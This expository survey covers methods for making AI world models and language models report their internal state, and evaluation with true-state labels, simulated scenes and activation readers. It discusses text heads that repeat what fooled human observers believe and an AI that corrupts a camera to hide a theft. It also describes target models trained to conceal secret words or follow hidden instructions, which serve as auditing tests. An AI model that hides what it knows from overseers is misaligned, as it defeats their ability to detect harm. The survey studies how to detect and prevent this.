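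For a developer who had to act immediately, Christiano and colleagues recommended training many text heads with different penalties and different data, and rejecting any plan for which even one head reports tampering. A human simulator would not be expected to report a theft that people couldn't detect, so a single warning deserves attention. The approach requires only one direct translator in the group, but the argument fails if training rewards text heads for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another. Canavan and colleagues tried a related idea, combining several probes trained without labels in the hope that at least one would track the truth. The combination sometimes did better than a single probe, but not reliably.

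## A world model described by a program that knows the true state

Developers would have less need for penalties if their labels could distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. This requires correct labels for scenes that fool an observer. Developers can get these labels from a simulated environment, because they can read its true state exactly and use a program called a narrator to turn that state into sentences.

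In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) trained a text head this way. They call the method Somniloquy, or sleep talking, because it describes plans that an agent has imagined but not yet carried out. For example, before a household robot starts cleaning, its owner might want to know which possessions it expects to throw away.

### How Somniloquy learns to describe a plan

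The predictor is Dreamer, a world model, meaning it learns how an agent's surroundings respond to the agent's actions. Its latent state combines a running memory of the past with variables for the present. Dreamer learns to reconstruct the agent's observations and predict rewards from this state. It also learns to predict the next latent state before the next observation arrives. By feeding each prediction back in, it can simulate a plan many steps long.

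The text head is a transformer of the kind that translates between languages, except that it reads a sequence of latent states instead of a foreign sentence. Training works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores its observations and actions along with the environment's true states.
2. Dreamer turns the stored observations into latent states.
3. The narrator, a set of hand-written rules, turns the true states from the same moments into a description.
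4. The text head predicts each word of that description from the latent states and the words before it.

The translation loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the words. Barker and Leonetti add it to Dreamer's own three losses:

L = β_pred L_pred + β_dyn L_dyn + β_rep L_rep + β_trans L_trans

With β_trans set to 10, the translation loss is about as large as the observation reconstruction loss. No part of the model receives the true state as input, so after training the model needs only observations.

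The developer chooses whether the translation loss can change the world model. If its gradient flows back into Dreamer, training also adjusts the latent states to make them easier to describe. If the developer blocks the gradient, Dreamer learns as it would have without text, and the text head can use only what the latent states contain. Somniloquy lets the gradient through by default.

A narrator also removes variation in wording, because its fixed rules always describe the same state with the same sentence. The designer decides what the descriptions include and how detailed they are.

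### What the tests measured

Barker and Leonetti tested descriptions of 16-step plans in two environments without randomness. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft, and AI2THOR is a realistic three-dimensional home. In AI2THOR, they used a kitchen and rewarded the agent the first time it picked up each object. The text head described a plan, the agent carried it out, and the narrator described what happened. They compared the two descriptions using BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

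Scores were high throughout training in Crafter, and good but lower and more variable in AI2THOR. Blocking the gradient made little difference to the descriptions. Letting it through seemed to help the agent earn more reward in the AI2THOR kitchen, but not in Crafter.

The Crafter result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers kept the same map for every episode of a training run. BLEU can also be high when the one word that matters is wrong. Suppose the narrator writes "the robber leaves and the diamond is in the pack" and the text head writes "the robber leaves and the diamond is in the vault". The two sentences share 9 of 10 single words, 8 of 9 pairs, 7 of 8 triples and 6 of 7 runs of four. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of these shares:

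(9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7)^(1/4) = 0.6^(1/4) ≈ 0.88

A third test used MiniGrid, a simple grid world, with teleporters that send the agent to a random destination. A single plan can't predict where the agent will land, so the researchers had Dreamer imagine 30 plans from each starting point and counted how often the descriptions named each destination. They compared these frequencies with the true probabilities using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If two destinations are equally likely but the descriptions name one 60% of the time and the other 40%, the distance is 0.1.

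Barker and Leonetti conclude that the descriptions captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately". Some distance is unavoidable, since 30 samples of an even two-way choice differ from 50% by about 7 points on average. But a text head that ignored the latent state and named destinations at random, in the right proportions, would score as well on this measure as one that reported where each imagined plan ended.

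In their last experiment, the researchers used the descriptions to reward agents. They trained the world model in a small grid room with randomly chosen actions, froze it, and then trained agents entirely inside it to reach goals such as "go to the red key". An agent earned a reward of 1 at the first step where the description of its imagined plan contained the goal, and 0 otherwise. After 100 updates, the agents succeeded every time in the real environment for all four goals.

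Like the search in the vault example, this kind of training could favor plans whose latent states the text head wrongly describes as success. That didn't happen here, which is encouraging, but the room never changed and the goals were easy to reach.

### FOREWARN and its handwritten narrations

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, also describe a Dreamer world model's forecasts in words, but for a real robot arm. The robot's control policy proposes 100 plans, which their system, FOREWARN, groups into six. The world model forecasts the outcome of each, a text head describes the forecasts, and a language model picks the plan that best suits the task.

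The text head is an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model from Meta's Llama family. The researchers replaced its image encoder with the world model and added a one-layer projector. They trained the projector and a small set of added weights, about 0.3% of the original model's size, and kept the world model frozen.

Wu and colleagues wrote the labels by hand from the robot's camera recordings, because no program could read out the true state of a real kitchen table. These narrations describe details such as whether the robot grasps a cup by the handle or the rim.

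The table gives the percentage of narrations that matched the correct one, as judged by the researchers.

| What produced the narration | Cup | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN, from forecast latent states | 87 | 75 |
| FOREWARN, from latent states computed after the event | 92 | 77 |
| The Llama model, trained on the current images and the plan, without a world model | 37 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, shown the forecast as pictures | 36 | 33 |
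| GPT-4o, shown pictures of the actual event | 61 | 43 |

The small difference between the first two rows suggests that many of the errors arise even without forecasting. GPT-4o had no training on these tasks and did badly even with real pictures, so the last two rows are only weak evidence that latent states contain details the pictures lack.

The narrations were good enough to help FOREWARN choose plans. With it, the robot succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials on three tasks, compared with 10% to 30% without it. When the researchers changed the instructions, for example by saying that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the robot still succeeded in 60% to 80%. Its success rate fell to between 0% and 20% with a classifier that judged the latent states directly, without words.

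FOREWARN's results don't show whether the text head is a human simulator or a direct translator. Anyone watching the recording can see where the gripper touches the cup, so both kinds of head would give the same narration.

Wu and colleagues also found evidence against word-overlap scores. They compared 48 narrations of three behaviors in pairs. ROUGE-L, a measure related to BLEU, couldn't cleanly separate pairs that described the same behavior from pairs that described different ones, because both kinds of pairs shared most of their words. A language model judge could roughly separate them. Scoring Somniloquy's descriptions with a language model judge, or fact by fact, would be worthwhile.

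### What true-state labels reward

With an observer's labels, the best text head needs nothing from the latent state z beyond what helps predict the observations. When a narrator writes the labels, each one is a function N of the true state s, and the text head with the lowest loss becomes:

q(t | z) = p(N(s) = t | z)

A text head trained on true-state labels learns to predict the probability that sentence t is true, given everything in the latent state z. The main advantage of these labels is that if z contains traces of a hidden theft, a text head that ignores them and repeats the fooled observer's answer has a higher loss than one that uses them.

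However, the formula contains the truth and not the predictor's belief. Here is how the two kinds of label treat a human simulator and a direct translator that are asked where the diamond is:

| Case | Truth | Predictor's belief | Observer's belief | Observer's labels favor | True-state labels favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary footage | Vault | Vault | Vault | Neither | Neither |
| Hidden theft that the predictor tracks | Robber's pack | Robber's pack | Vault | Human simulator | Direct translator |
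| Hidden theft that the predictor misses | Robber's pack | Vault | Vault | Neither | Neither, as both are wrong |
| False alarm by the predictor | Vault | Robber's pack | Vault | Human simulator | Human simulator |
| Theft by a gang that is faster than the predictor expects | Abroad | Robber's pack | Vault | Human simulator | Neither, as both are wrong |

True-state labels help the direct translator only in the second case, where only the predictor notices a theft, and they penalize it in the fourth, where the predictor raises a false alarm. Suppose that 5% of training clips are thefts only the predictor notices, 1% are false alarms, and each text head gives its own answer a probability of 99%. In every 100 clips, the human simulator loses about 23 nats on the thefts, while the direct translator loses about 4.6 on the false alarm. With a less accurate predictor, the direct translator could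 lose more than the human simulator.

Both can have a higher loss than a text head that corrects the predictor. Suppose the latent state encodes the diamond as "in the robber's pack" in 100 clips, but in 80 of them it has already gone abroad. The best text head gives "abroad" a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.50 nats. A text head that reports the encoded location with 99% confidence has an average loss of about 3.7 nats.

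For somebody who only wants the diamond back, the corrected answer is better. But a correction learned in one environment may be wrong in another. It can also hide the belief an agent is acting on. If a robot's world model represents a table as empty, the robot may sweep its arm across it. A text head trained to correct this mistake would report a glass on the table, and the owner might conclude that the robot will avoid it. Barker and Leonetti want to know what the agent expects, but their labels describe its expectations only to the extent that those expectations are correct.

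How strongly training rewards a text head for correcting the predictor depends on which latent states it trains on. Somniloquy's text head trains on states that Dreamer computed after seeing each observation. These states contain few forecasting errors, so the text head has little chance to learn to correct a long forecast. FOREWARN's text head trains on forecasts, with labels that describe what happened afterward, so its loss rewards correcting the forecasts.

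Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that they can't tell translation errors from model errors. If the description says that the agent will pick up an apple and the agent doesn't, Dreamer may have made a wrong prediction, or the text head may have mistranslated a correct one. Correct descriptions are ambiguous too, because a text head can correct an error in Dreamer's prediction.

Wu and colleagues scored the two parts separately. The world model was correct about 80% of the time for the cup and 75% for the bag, while the narration was correct 90% of the time for the cup and 70% for the bag. A person can check a forecast like this by looking at the pictures the world model's decoder produces from it, but only for facts the pictures show.

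### Whether labels should change the predictor

With an open gradient, training on true-state labels can also lower the loss by changing what the predictor represents. In the table, the predictor could start to track a theft that it previously missed. The description would then be correct partly because training the narrator had added that information to the predictor. Blocking the gradient is therefore better for finding out what a predictor already represents, while opening it may produce a better predictor.

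*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests such training on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The researchers first trained a Dreamer model on color images alone, and the safety policy learned inside it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. They then trained another model that still received only color images but learned to reconstruct infrared images as well. Its policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

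The second model hadn't learned to see temperature. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot a linear probe could remove. With Y as the safety label and X as the observation, they used this lower bound on the information that X contains about Y:

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

The result was 22% of H(Y) for the color model, 80% for infrared images and 15% for the color model trained to reconstruct infrared. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting a pan cools it, even though the model couldn't determine how hot the pan was. Its policy lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures than a policy with an infrared camera did.

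Sometimes labels barely change the predictor, even when the observations contain the answer. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze containing a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, making the same push dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The camera showed the block in both. A safety filter, which rejects actions it classifies as dangerous, had to tell the two scenes apart using only a latent state and the proposed push.

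The filter got both scenes right in 0% of pairs with an ordinary world model, 10% with a world model also trained on the safety labels, and 86% with a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The researchers trained each world model only once, so adding labels might work better with other settings. But a developer can't assume that training a world model on labels will put the labeled fact into its latent state.

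Mootz and colleagues also point out that if two situations produce exactly the same latent state, nothing that reads only that state can tell them apart. Correct labels can therefore teach a text head how common thefts are among clips with a given latent state, but not which of those clips contain one.

### Better labels from people

Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to get better labels from people. For each, they assumed the method would work as well as it possibly could, then looked for a bad text head that would still fit the labels.

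The first idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A text head that predicts this observer gets the label wrong.

The counterexample is a text head that does the best inference it can in human terms. It takes the predicted video and the actions and checks all 100 weaknesses, as a far more patient human observer would. It finds weakness 9, so its answer matches the operator's label. It fails only when the predictor is wrong too, and in those cases a direct translator also fails, so the labels can't distinguish the two. But suppose the vault's AI system later corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that nobody knows. Inference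 in human concepts can't reveal this, however thorough it is, so the text head will report that the diamond is safe.

This text head matters more than the simple human simulator because it remains a problem as labels improve. Better labels require better reasoning, but the head can still reason entirely in human terms without using the predictor's conclusions.

The second idea is to use AI assistants to expand what people understand. They might propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until people learn the fact about transistors. The operator could use such facts to create harder training examples. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than explaining it to people. A future network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone has enough computation to train one that explains why. The bad text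 head then answers using the best understanding that people can reach with a given amount of computation, and it fails when the predictor has information beyond that understanding.

The third idea, imitative generalization, searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would help them predict best. This could close the gap between what training finds and what science finds. But the best picture might not include diamonds or robbers, so people could use it to predict the video without knowing how to label the diamond's location. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens sending us the code for a simulation of our universe. People might well recognize which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, but the researchers want a procedure for finding those parts that works for any model.

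### Which of these problems a narrator avoids

A narrator program in a simulated environment can look up where the diamond is, so it doesn't have to work out how a theft happened. It can also describe that location in words, because the environment's programmers gave the diamond a position and a name. If the environment tracked only atoms, someone would first have to define "diamond" in terms of atoms. A predictor trained in a world of named objects may learn concepts that are unusually easy to translate, so success in simulation is weaker evidence about predictors of the real world.

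The text head that reasons in human terms is harder to rule out. People wrote the rules of the simulated environment, so good reasoning from the video and the actions will often reveal the true state. When it does, this text head and a direct translator get the same loss from true-state labels. An ideal observer would miss especially little in a deterministic game with a fixed map, like the version of Crafter in Somniloquy's tests.

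To separate the two, a developer needs training examples in which the predictor knows something that human-style reasoning about the observations wouldn't reveal. One way to create them is to let a planner exploit unnoticed bugs in the environment. The narrator would still label the outcome correctly, but the predictor would have to learn the bug. The other way is to give the predictor a sensor that the observer lacks. This is easier to arrange, but it tests a gap in information, whereas Christiano and colleagues worry most about a gap in understanding.

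Whatever a text head learns from a narrator, it would still have to carry over from simulated scenes to real video.

### The same-picture test

A developer can test a text head on two latent states that decode to the same picture but encode different hidden facts. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both, while a direct translator gives different answers.

Suppose that a simulated robot puts a ball into one of two identical closed boxes. It has a touch sensor that tells it which box, but the camera's view is blocked until both boxes are closed. The test could work like this:

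1. Run many pairs of episodes that differ only in which box holds the ball. Keep the pairs whose decoded videos match throughout, including the frames before the boxes closed.
2. Train a probe on other episodes to check that the latent state contains the ball's location. If it doesn't, no text head could pass.
3. Have the world model imagine opening each box, and decode the resulting picture. This shows where the predictor expects the ball to be.
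4. Ask the text head where the ball is, and compare its answers with the pictures from step 3.

The third step records the predictor's belief without relying on the text head, which Somniloquy's evaluation did not do. It works for any hidden fact that some action would make visible. A probe alone isn't enough, because V-JEPA 2's encoder output revealed the ball in the closed box while its predictor forecast an empty box. In such a case, true-state labels would probably teach a text head to report the ball, but a direct translator would report an empty box.

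The score should count a pair as correct only if both answers are correct. A text head that always gives the same answer for both members of a pair gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs. One that uses the latent state as a source of random numbers gets about a quarter of the pairs right.

The meaning of a good score also depends on whether the text head has trained on such pairs. If it has, with true-state labels, a good score shows that it can use hidden information when the labels require it. If its training labels all came from scenes that an observer could judge correctly, a good score would be much stronger evidence that text heads learn to translate by default, as the optimists in machine learning expect.

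Neither Barker and Leonetti nor Wu and colleagues ran a test like this. The closest experiment, by Mootz and colleagues, has the reverse problem, because the two pictures in each pair differed but the ordinary world model's latent states were almost identical. A text head reading those states would give the same answer for both scenes, and without the second step a developer might mistake it for a human simulator.

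Kim and colleagues' robot would suit the test. It tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and the two look the same to the camera until something spills. One world model received only images, and another also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper. The researchers calibrated both systems to allow few spills, and each spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the model with touch allowed the robot to pour in 60% of trials, and the image-only model in 18%. The model with touch therefore distinguishes full bottles from empty ones and uses the difference in its forecasts. A text head attached to it could answer whether the bottle is full, which the researchers could check by looking inside.

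## Spatial questions answered from simulated 3D scenes

A narrator can label simulated scenes correctly, but developers usually want descriptions of real ones. Researchers have tested how well training on simulated scenes carries over to real ones by teaching vision-language models about spatial details, which people tend to leave out of captions. A program answers thousands of questions about simulated rooms, a model trains on the answers, and the researchers test the model on real photos and videos.

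The method goes back to *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a set of computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes. A program filled in question templates and computed each answer from the data that described the scene.

### How a program writes the questions

Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SIMS-V*, generate questions about videos of simulated homes. They use AI2-THOR, the environment from Somniloquy's kitchen tests, together with ProcTHOR, which designs and furnishes homes automatically:

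1. ProcTHOR builds a home with three to eight rooms and about 30 to 50 objects.
2. A simulated agent walks to the center of each room and turns in a full circle while the simulator renders its view as a video.
3. The program records the position of every object and which objects are visible in each frame.
4. It puts object names into templates, such as one that asks whether the lamp is to the left, right or back of someone who stands by the sofa and faces the television.
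5. It computes the answer and discards unclear questions, such as those about objects that barely appear.

Suppose the sofa is at (0, 0), the television at (0, 3) and the lamp at (−2, 1), in meters. A person at the sofa facing the television would have to turn left by arccos(1/√5), or about 63°, to face the lamp. The template uses "back" only for angles of at least 135°, so the answer is "left". For distances, the program measures between the closest points of two objects. For order of appearance, it looks up the first frame that shows each object. This method produced 203,048 questions about 2,507 videos.

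A label can be true of a scene but impossible to work out from the picture, for instance because one object hides another. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) notes this problem for rendered 3D scenes. Training on such labels rewards guessing, as does training on radiologists' comparisons with an earlier X-ray that the model never receives. Brown and colleagues' visibility rules reduce the problem, but their model samples at most 64 frames from videos of up to 1,800, so it may still miss an object.

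The same rules also remove most hidden facts, which a developer needs to tell a human simulator from a direct translator. The labels are still better than a describer's in two respects. A program doesn't skip facts that people find uninteresting, and it can measure distances that people can only estimate.

### Results on real photos and videos

*SAT* (Ray, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used pictures of ProcTHOR homes and included questions about movement, such as whether turning left and walking forward would bring the viewer closer to the sofa. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired a picture with a description of how an object moves and a question about the scene afterward. All three projects improved models on real scenes without training them on real spatial questions. The table gives scores out of 100.

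| Simulated training questions | Model | Real-world test | Before | After | A leading or larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS-V, 25,000 | LLaVA-Video-7B | VSI-Bench, videos of rooms | 36.0 | 44.4 | LLaVA-Video-72B: 41.2 |
| SAT, 175,000 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | CV-Bench, photos | 51.7 | 75.6 | GPT-4o: 78.9 |
| FlowBench, 420,000 | Qwen3-VL-8B | FlowBench-Real, scenes from robot videos | 42.7 | 59.6 | GPT-6 Astra: 89.9 |

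Brown and colleagues reached a score of 42.5 with only 5,000 questions about distances in meters, directions from a given viewpoint and order of appearance. This mix of three question types did better than one that imitated VSI-Bench's full range, whatever the amount of data. The model's score rose from 31.9 to 58.3 for order of appearance and from 15.2 to 35.2 for distance.

On kinds of question that weren't in the training mix, scores rose by 14.0 points for room size and 9.7 for which object is closest to another, but fell by 5.7 for object size and 3.2 for counting. In SAT, adding questions about movement to those about still scenes raised the CV-Bench score from 66.4 to 75.6, although CV-Bench has only still scenes.

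In FlowBench's simulated scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.3% after training, while people scored 64.2% on a small sample, so human labels for these scenes would have contained many mistakes. In real scenes, people scored 77.2%, well above the trained model.

Liu and colleagues also showed the model real pictures of the outcome, so that it no longer had to imagine the movement. This raised its score by 13.1 points before training and 14.0 points after. The training had improved how the model read spatial relations in real pictures but hadn't reduced the number of points it lost when it had to imagine a change.

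FlowBench also tests PSI-0.6, a model that can both answer questions and predict pictures. After training to answer directly, it scored 73.1% on simulated scenes. A version that first generated a picture of the outcome and then answered from it scored 50.7%, partly because the generated pictures lost objects mentioned in the questions. The higher score could mislead someone who wants to know what outcome a model predicts, since a direct answer may not match the picture the model would generate.

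Robot developers have also adopted this method. *SimVLA* (2026) describes about a million questions computed from simulated scenes, including some about how much of its task a robot has completed.

### The template author's habits

Whoever writes a template makes choices that a describer would otherwise make. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bowl that is in front of a car from one point of view and behind it from another. Both answers are correct, and the dataset's designer decides which one the model learns. Two people who took the FlowBench test said it felt unnatural to judge thresholds in centimeters from one picture.

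Templates also produce regularities in the answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that more than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". They trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with the same templates from other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the videos.

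Those 10,000 questions didn't come from a simulator, but simulated scenes can have similar regularities. The researchers made a harder version of VSI-Bench by removing 54% of its questions, mostly ones a model could answer from such patterns. The SIMS-V training still raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score by 7.7 points on this version, compared with 8.4 on the original. That is good evidence that the model learned to use the videos, but it isn't conclusive, because training on the 10,000 templated questions still raised the score without videos by 11.7 points on the harder version. Testing the SIMS-V model without videos would be more direct.

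*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with MindCube, where two models scored around 50 without images, about the same as a version of DyVA scored with them.

FlowBench's generator favors movements that change the answer, so a model can't succeed by ignoring the movement. But this could teach a different shortcut, picking an answer that isn't true before the movement. On simulated scenes, the trained Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better when it had to imagine the outcome than when it saw it (76.3% versus 73.9%), which Liu and colleagues attribute to biases in training.

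### Questions without a template

The clearest test of what happens when people ask their own questions uses CLEVR. For *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), crowd workers wrote questions about CLEVR's pictures that they thought would be hard for a smart robot. Each question had to have an answer that already occurred in CLEVR.

*Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions* (2024) reports that models of that period could answer more than 97% of CLEVR's templated questions. *VQA with no questions-answers training* (2018) reports that three leading models scored between 54.0% and 57.4% on the crowd workers' questions. Further training on human-written questions raised the scores to between 66.6% and 81.5%. The pictures were of the same kind, so the initial drop came from new wording and from questions that needed other knowledge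 or reasoning.

Models that start from a large language model handle new wording better. In *Geo3DVQA* (2025), a model trained on templated questions about aerial photos lost about 9 points when GPT-4 rephrased them, but stayed clearly ahead of the untrained model. *VISTA* (2026) found that most models did better with template-like descriptions than with free-form ones, but Qwen3-VL, the strongest model tested, did slightly better with free-form ones.

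A rephrased question is still about a fact that the template's author chose. OpenEQA is a harder test because people wrote its questions about indoor scenes. Training on SIMS-V's questions raised LLaVA-Video-7B's OpenEQA score from 34.6 to 43.2, but LLaVA-OneVision-7B's only from 42.1 to 42.2. The improvement may therefore depend on what the model could already do.

Training on simulated scenes is less likely to help with facts that the simulator doesn't represent. One part of BLINK, a test with real photos, covers relations such as "looking away" and "surrounding", often involving people. Training on SAT raised LLaVA-1.5's score on this part by 2.8 points and lowered LLaVA-Video's by 2.1. On BLINK's questions about depth, which the simulator can compute, the same training raised the two models' scores by 20.2 and 10.5 points.

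### Simulated homes and real ones

Training images may not need to look realistic. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-VL-8B only on images of simple shapes, with labels from the model itself. Its results on two sets of spatial questions about real photos still improved by 9.7% and 3.3%.

Differences in what the scenes contain seem to matter more. *Cambrian-S* (2025) trained a model on one source of spatial questions at a time. About 5,200 questions from annotated real videos raised the model's VSI-Bench score from 28.5 to 41.6, while about 20,100 questions from ProcTHOR videos raised it only to 36.4. But the real videos' advantage came entirely from questions about counting and room size. On the other six kinds of question, training on the ProcTHOR videos produced scores almost 6 points higher on average.

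The ProcTHOR questions lowered the model's room-size score from 22.2 to 3.8, probably because these homes have many rooms and the SIMS-V question template uses their combined area, so the model may have learned to predict much larger areas. Brown and colleagues' mix had no room-size questions, yet it improved room-size answers. This suggests that distances between objects transfer better from simulated to real homes than quantities whose usual values differ between the two.

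Other projects also had trouble with counting. Training only on SIMS-V's open-ended counting questions lowered the model's counting score on VSI-Bench by 22.4 points. All three vision-language models that Liu and colleagues trained got better at counting nearby objects in simulated scenes but worse at it in real ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 24.5% to 57.3% in simulation and fell from 38.2% to 29.5% in real scenes.

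These projects offer little evidence about physics. The homes in SIMS-V's videos stay still while the camera moves, and each movement in FlowBench shifts one rigid object without turning it. Training on them gives a model no examples of spilled liquid, folding cloth or collapsing piles. If a developer simulated these things badly, the labels would match the simulation but not the real world.

### When to pay people instead

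Ray and colleagues compared simulated labels with two alternatives on LLaVA-1.5-13B. One used software to estimate depth in real photos. The other turned existing human labels, such as whether a cat is touching a sofa, into questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on real images.

| Added training questions | Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Relations, often involving people (BLINK) | Movement and viewpoint (SAT's real test) |
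|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 69.9 | 41.6 |
| 225,000 from estimated depth | 54.5 | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| 200,000 from human labels | 55.9 | 69.9 | 45.4 |
| 127,000 about still simulated scenes | 66.4 | 66.4 | 46.0 |
| All 175,000 simulated questions | 75.6 | 72.7 | 54.9 |

Simulated labels were much better for relations that depend on geometry. Human labels covered a wider range of relations, which probably explains why they preserved the BLINK score, while questions about still simulated scenes lowered it. SAT's test of movement has only 150 questions, so small differences in the last column mean little.

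New instructions can also get people to mention what they usually leave out. Kamath and colleagues paid their caption writers $15 an hour, whereas a program can compute another thousand distances at almost no cost once somebody has built the scenes. A simulator is usually the better choice for distances, directions and order of appearance.

Having a language model write the descriptions is cheap, but it can repeat the original problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, with instructions to include counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues found that many of these details were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right. In FlowBench, a language model wrote the reasoning behind the computed answers. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.8% on real scenes after training on this reasoning, compared with 59.6% after training on the answers alone.

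People are better labelers when the answer isn't in the simulator's data. A simulator stores where a knife and a child are, but not whether the situation is dangerous or whether the person holding the knife means to put it away. A developer could write a rule that any knife within a meter of a child is dangerous, but the labels would then reflect that developer's idea of danger, applied without exceptions. People who watch real scenes can consider the circumstances, though training on their labels again rewards a text head for predicting what they believe.

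Developers can also combine the two methods by having people mark the objects in scans of real rooms and then having a program generate the questions. *Cambrian-S* uses 92,145 questions made this way from 1,201 videos in one collection. Training on them raised the VSI-Bench score to 56.3, though the benchmark draws on the same collection. Training on a mix of real and simulated sources raised it to 63.2. The combined method gives exact answers about real rooms, but only about the marked objects.

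## Language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations

A program can compute correct labels about a simulated room, but researchers also need control over the predictor to test whether a text head reports the predictor's state. They have the most control when the predictor is a language model. Its observations are the text it receives, so researchers can give another model the same observations. They can also train a new fact into a copy of the predictor and compare the copy with the original on the same text.

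Researchers usually call the predictor the target model. The text head is a second language model, called the reader, that takes in the target's activations and answers questions about them.

### Where the training answers come from

Nobody can look at a list of activations and write down what it means. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got around this by controlling what the target had been told. They made each training example as follows:

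1. They put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before a user's message.
2. They ran the target on this text and recorded its activations at one layer.
3. Another language model wrote a question about the assistant, such as what tone it uses, with an answer based on the instruction.
4. They inserted the activations into the first layer of a copy of the target and trained the copy to produce the answer.

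In some examples, they withheld the activations for the instruction, so the reader had to rely on traces the instruction had left in the later text.

The researchers know the answers because they chose the instruction. But the answers describe the prompt, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the activations. If the target model ignored an instruction to talk like a pirate, the label would still be "like a pirate".

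Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of added weights. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the system adds the target's vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

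The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 500, the system adds a vector of length 10 that points in v's direction. Replacing h, as Pan and colleagues had done, made the activations grow too large during training.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
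- Predicting up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) before or after the passage that the activations came from. This kind made up about 600,000 of the examples.

### Secrets that never appear in the text

All the training activations came from the original target model. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on copies of it that had learned new facts or habits. In a game called Taboo, each of 20 copies gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals.

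Another target follows instructions encoded in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. This result is weaker evidence of access to the target's state, because the instructions use a standard encoding that another model could decode from the prompt text.

The oracles could also describe a difference between two models. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of a copy trained on, for example, risky financial advice. An auditing program could typically identify the subject of the extra training from the oracle's description of the difference. The program did about as well when it used, instead of the oracle, a method that needed tuning for each task.

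An oracle's answer comes with no indication of how reliable it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret words, and they were right in 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number did not help. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about the same secret word, "blue". When the researchers instead sampled 20 answers in each case, 75% agreed with the right answer in the first case and 10% with the wrong answer in the second.

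### How much the text alone explains

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether readers reveal anything that isn't available from the target's input. They used a test from earlier work on readers, with questions such as what currency the United States uses. The target was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the reader was a copy trained on LatentQA's data. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy the question and the input text but no activations.

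They also trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Question | Reader with activations | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
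| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With Ministral, another model of the same size, the reader averaged 0.61 and the text-only baseline 0.68. So these scores can't show that a reader uses anything from the activations except the input. The rebuilt text shows that the activations contain enough of the input for a reader to answer from that alone, but it doesn't show whether readers do so.

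### Facts that only one model knows

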